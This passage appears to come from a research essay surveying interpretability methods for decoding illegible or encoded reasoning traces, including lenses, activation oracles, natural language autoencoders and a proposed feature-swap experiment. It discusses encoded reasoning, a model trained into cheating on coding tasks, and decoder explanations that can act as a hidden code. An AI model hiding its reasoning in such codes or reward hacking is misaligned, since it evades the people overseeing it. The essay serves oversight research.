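An experiment with an artificial code seems to be the closest anyone has come to reading an illegible trace this way. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) used ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "dog" becomes "qbt". They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model, already trained on R1's outputs, on 85,500 of its own responses after converting the reasoning to ROT-13 and leaving the answers in English.

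Fang and Marks then asked the model 50 two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that the first American woman in space came from. The model reasoned in cipher and usually got the steps right, naming the correct state 84% of the time. In the later middle layers, the logit lens often returned the English word the model was spelling out in cipher. To translate whole traces, they took the top token at each position, dropped repeats, and used a small model to turn the list into a paragraph. When they used a larger model to compare the paragraph with the true text, it showed that much of the reasoning had survived, especially when they kept only the lens's high-confidence tokens.

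The lens can therefore recover the concepts behind a changed notation, at least when the notation is simple and the concepts have stayed the same. Fang and Marks's fine-tuning made that likely because it changed the model only slightly and left W alone, so the directions for English words stayed where they were. They warn that a code produced by reinforcement learning may not map onto English so neatly. A real unreadable trace would also have no true text to compare the translation with, and a model asked to make a paragraph out of loosely related words will usually produce one, so a coherent translation could still be wrong.

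There appears to be no published study that applies such tools to traces that outcome training itself made illegible.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct the logit lens in a different way. They measure how a small change to an activation h at one position changes the final activation at that position and every later one. These rates of change form a matrix, called a Jacobian. Averaging it over positions and a thousand text samples gives one matrix J for each layer, and the new lens is

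lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

If J leaves the activation unchanged, this is the logit lens. Because J averages over many contexts and includes later positions, the top tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, not necessarily next. The tuned lens, by contrast, tends to show the model's next word and miss the steps before it.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Their lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. To check that the model was using this concept, they measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and swapped the two amounts. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus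 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Only about 25 of these word directions are noticeably active at once, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. But they affect the model's answers more than that small share suggests. Gurnee and colleagues built a separate probe for each unspoken concept and split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer on 61% of questions. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, or 6% when they stopped the change from spreading back into the word directions. The researchers compare this small set of directions to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain makes a few of its contents available to many processes at once.

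Claude's unwritten reasoning passed mainly through representations tied to words, which bears on the detachment view. However, the questions made this result more likely, because Gurnee and colleagues chose ones whose hidden step had a one-word name.

Gurnee and colleagues also followed a model through reinforcement learning. Researchers had fine-tuned it on documents about cheating in programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments where it learned to cheat. On 40 ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began its reply. These words already appeared after the fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning strengthened them. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning builds on existing human concepts, but the researchers counted words from a fixed list, so they could not have found a concept without a name.

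### What a word list cannot show

The lens returns tokens from the model's vocabulary, whatever the activation contains. If an ordinary concept's name takes several tokens, the lens shows only part of it, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Gurnee and colleagues partly solve this for about 12,700 words by having Claude write passages that lead up to each word, then averaging the activations at the point where the word would come next. This method can't be used for a concept that no language has named, because there is no word for the passages to lead up to.

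A concept without a name might therefore appear as several loosely related words, or not at all. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top tokens. They do not know whether these were noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something they failed to recognise. Readings like these would be expected if the detachment view were correct, but also if the lens were faulty.

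The lens can miss semantic drift because it labels each direction with the token that the direction makes the model write. If o3 has its own use for "illusions", the lens may still return "illusions". The parcel model would write "fragile" both before and after it began to sort by what breaks on the belt, so its label would not change. The lens is therefore less useful for detecting a familiar word's change of meaning than in cases like the cipher experiment, where the word in the network differs from the word on the page.

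Some computation also bypasses the word directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. They conclude that well-practised routines do not need the workspace. Long outcome training on one kind of task seems likely to produce such routines.

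When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active word directions, the model's performance on school arithmetic fell much less if it could write out its reasoning than if it had to answer at once. They suggest that the written text stores intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, the lens may show less inside a reasoning trace, where people most want to use it, than on the short factual questions where it works best.

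### One concept in several languages

Human languages are the clearest known case of different notations expressing the same concepts. When Sonnet 4.5 is asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), it answers 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger", along with "Chinese". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). Changing the concept through its English label therefore changed the answer, which the model still gave in Chinese.

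Other models show the same division between what to say and which language to say it in. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, examines how Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, makes a verb agree with its subject. In both English and Spanish, one component adds a signal for singular or plural, and a few neurons in the last layers respond to it. The signal lies along the same direction in both languages, and changing the signal affects the model's predictions.

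*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds that models process equivalent questions in different languages with largely the same internal circuits. Intervening on a small set of language features in the final layers changed the language of the output. The shared representations emerged in models trained on different mixtures of languages, even when no language dominated, so the shared concepts are not just a side effect of training mostly on English.

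These results make the notation view more plausible because they show that a network can keep the same concepts while using different words. They do not show that a notation developed under outcome reward would work the same way. Speakers of Spanish and Chinese write about the same world, so reusing concepts helps a model predict text in both languages. Only o3 writes in its dialect, so this reason for sharing concepts may not apply to it.

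### Models that describe activations

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to each other. Some researchers therefore train a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about activations, using examples whose answers were known from the text. The training also included simple classification tasks and predicting the text around an activation. In one test, they fine-tuned another model to hint at the secret word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle identified both the word and the fact that the model was playing a hinting game.

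For an unreadable passage, though, the right answer is what nobody knows. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains the company's way round this, which is to test whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set out the method. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written explanation. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer with the reward

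−|h − ĥ|²

while the reconstructor learns to make better estimates. After training, the explanations let the reconstructor recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Researchers have used the method to find the cause of at least one real problem. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

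Researchers can also use explanations to intervene on a model. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model used the new rhyme about half the time, sometimes in a clumsy line.

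### False descriptions that work almost as well

A decoder trained on human language gives a human-sounding answer whatever activation it receives. Rewarding it for reconstruction does not solve this, because the explanation need not be true, or even readable, to earn the reward. Much the same is true of a reasoning trace under outcome reward, where only the final result counts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable with a KL penalty and by first training both copies on summaries that Claude wrote. They acknowledge that the explanations still contain false details, though usually on the right theme.

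*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the reward constrains the explanations. Its authors trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's honest guesses about what the model might be thinking. The other started from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. A language model then checked the final explanations against the text:

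| | Honest start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance recovered | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two kinds of explanation worked almost equally well, although nearly every claim in the second was false. Reinforcement learning also made the honest explanations less accurate. The authors suspect that a few true details provide most of the useful information. Even the false explanations usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained on only the paragraph about that word recovered 67% of the variance. False claims might also vary with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor can learn, which would make them a private code written in English sentences.

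Training did remove some useless material. When Claude was made to end each guess with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. Larger models also do better. But the difference between "fragile" and "breaks on this belt" is a detail, and in Anthropic's own tests only 24% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about details were plausible, compared with 64% of its claims about the general theme of a text.

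### Controls for a decoder

The simplest control is to give the decoder an activation unrelated to the passage. Random numbers are one choice, but a decoder may produce obvious nonsense for them just because they look unlike any real activation. Activations from a different passage make a harder test. People would then try to match each description to its passage. If they do no better than chance, the descriptions contain nothing specific to the passage.

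Another control is to ask the oracle about facts that the text does not reveal, such as the secret word that Karvonen and colleagues used. This matters because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes, an oracle can rebuild the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. Given the activation on "overshadow", it might recover the sentence about developers and users, then guess "override" as any reader would. Researchers should therefore put the same question to a language model that is given the passage but not the activations. Only what the oracle gets right beyond what that model gets right can count as reading the network.

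A good description should also predict what happens when researchers intervene. If "watchers" means graders, weakening the features behind the word should reduce the model's reasoning about its score without affecting its reasoning about, for example, an inspector in the story.

None of these controls shows what a decoder does with a concept that has no name, so researchers would have to construct such a concept. They could train a model to sort parcels by a rule that depends on forty measurements, confirm that people cannot learn the rule, and ask the decoder what the model's category means. If the decoder confidently labels the category "fragile objects", its reports that o3's words have human meanings deserve little trust.

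### Replacing a word inside the network

Reading an activation always involves some interpretation. A more decisive experiment would put a human concept in the place of the strange one and see whether the reasoning still works. Earlier studies supply most of the technique. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), for example, intervenes on individual activations from a reasoning trace and measures the effect on what the model writes next. For a word like "overshadow", the experiment could go as follows:

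1. Train an open model on outcomes alone, with no KL penalty and no reward for readability, and save checkpoints. Continue until its traces contain words in unfamiliar roles.
2. Choose a word that has become much more common. Have people study half of its uses and propose a plain equivalent, such as "override". Keep the other half for the test.
3. Fit one set of features to an early and a late checkpoint, with a crosscoder. In each test passage, record which features are active on "overshadow". Then write "override" in its place and record the features that are active on that.
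4. Restore the original passage. At the odd word, subtract the first group of features from the activation and add the second. Do this at every layer from an early one upwards, because later tokens can read the word's activations at any layer.
5. Let the model continue many times from that point. Record its next few steps as well as its final answer, since it may notice a problem and work out the lost step again.
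6. Repeat the test with the features removed and nothing added, and with the features of an unrelated word.

If z and y are the strengths of the two groups of features, and d and e their directions, the new activation in step 4 is

h′ = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ yⱼeⱼ

The word itself stays in the text, and the model runs as many forward passes as before. This avoids a weakness of Jose's experiment, in which cutting the trace removed computation and useful text along with the gibberish.

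The main measure would be how much of the lost accuracy the plain equivalent restores:

recovery = (accuracy with equivalent − accuracy with features removed) / (original accuracy − accuracy with features removed)

If the model originally solves 80% of the problems, 50% with the features removed and 74% with the equivalent in their place, recovery is 0.8. That figure needs a benchmark, because the intervention is crude and even a perfect translation would score below 1. The swaps in Claude failed at least 30% of the time, even with concepts as ordinary as spiders and ants. Researchers could run the same procedure on an undisputed pair, such as 至少 and "at least". If that pair also scores about 0.8, "override" is as good a translation as the method can detect.

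The three views predict different results:

| Measurement | Notation view | Detachment view | No-content view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the odd word's features | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Substitute the plain equivalent's features | Recovery matches the undisputed pair | Recovery is lower, especially in unusual cases | Little change |
| Substitute an unrelated word's features | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy stays low | Little change |
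| Look for the features in the early checkpoint | Present, usually with other words | Some are absent, and people cannot learn them | New ones do not affect answers |

When removing the features makes no difference, the recovery score is meaningless because there is no loss to restore. Schoen's experience with "illusions" suggests that, for the same word, removal might make no difference in one passage and cause a large loss in another. Researchers should therefore report results for each passage as well as the average.

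Low recovery alone would not establish detachment. People may have proposed the wrong equivalent, or the crosscoder may have missed part of the concept. Researchers would need to try other words and longer phrases, then test whether people can learn the features from examples.

High recovery can mislead too, if the test problems are too ordinary. In the parcel example, the word kept its spelling, so the experimenter would have to take the strengths that "fragile" had in the early checkpoint for the same parcels and write them into the later model. The later model would then send 80 of the 100 parcels the right way, and the experimenter might attribute the other 20 errors to the intervention itself. But the packers' concept and the model's concept disagree only on those 20 parcels, so the experiment should include as many cases like them as possible.
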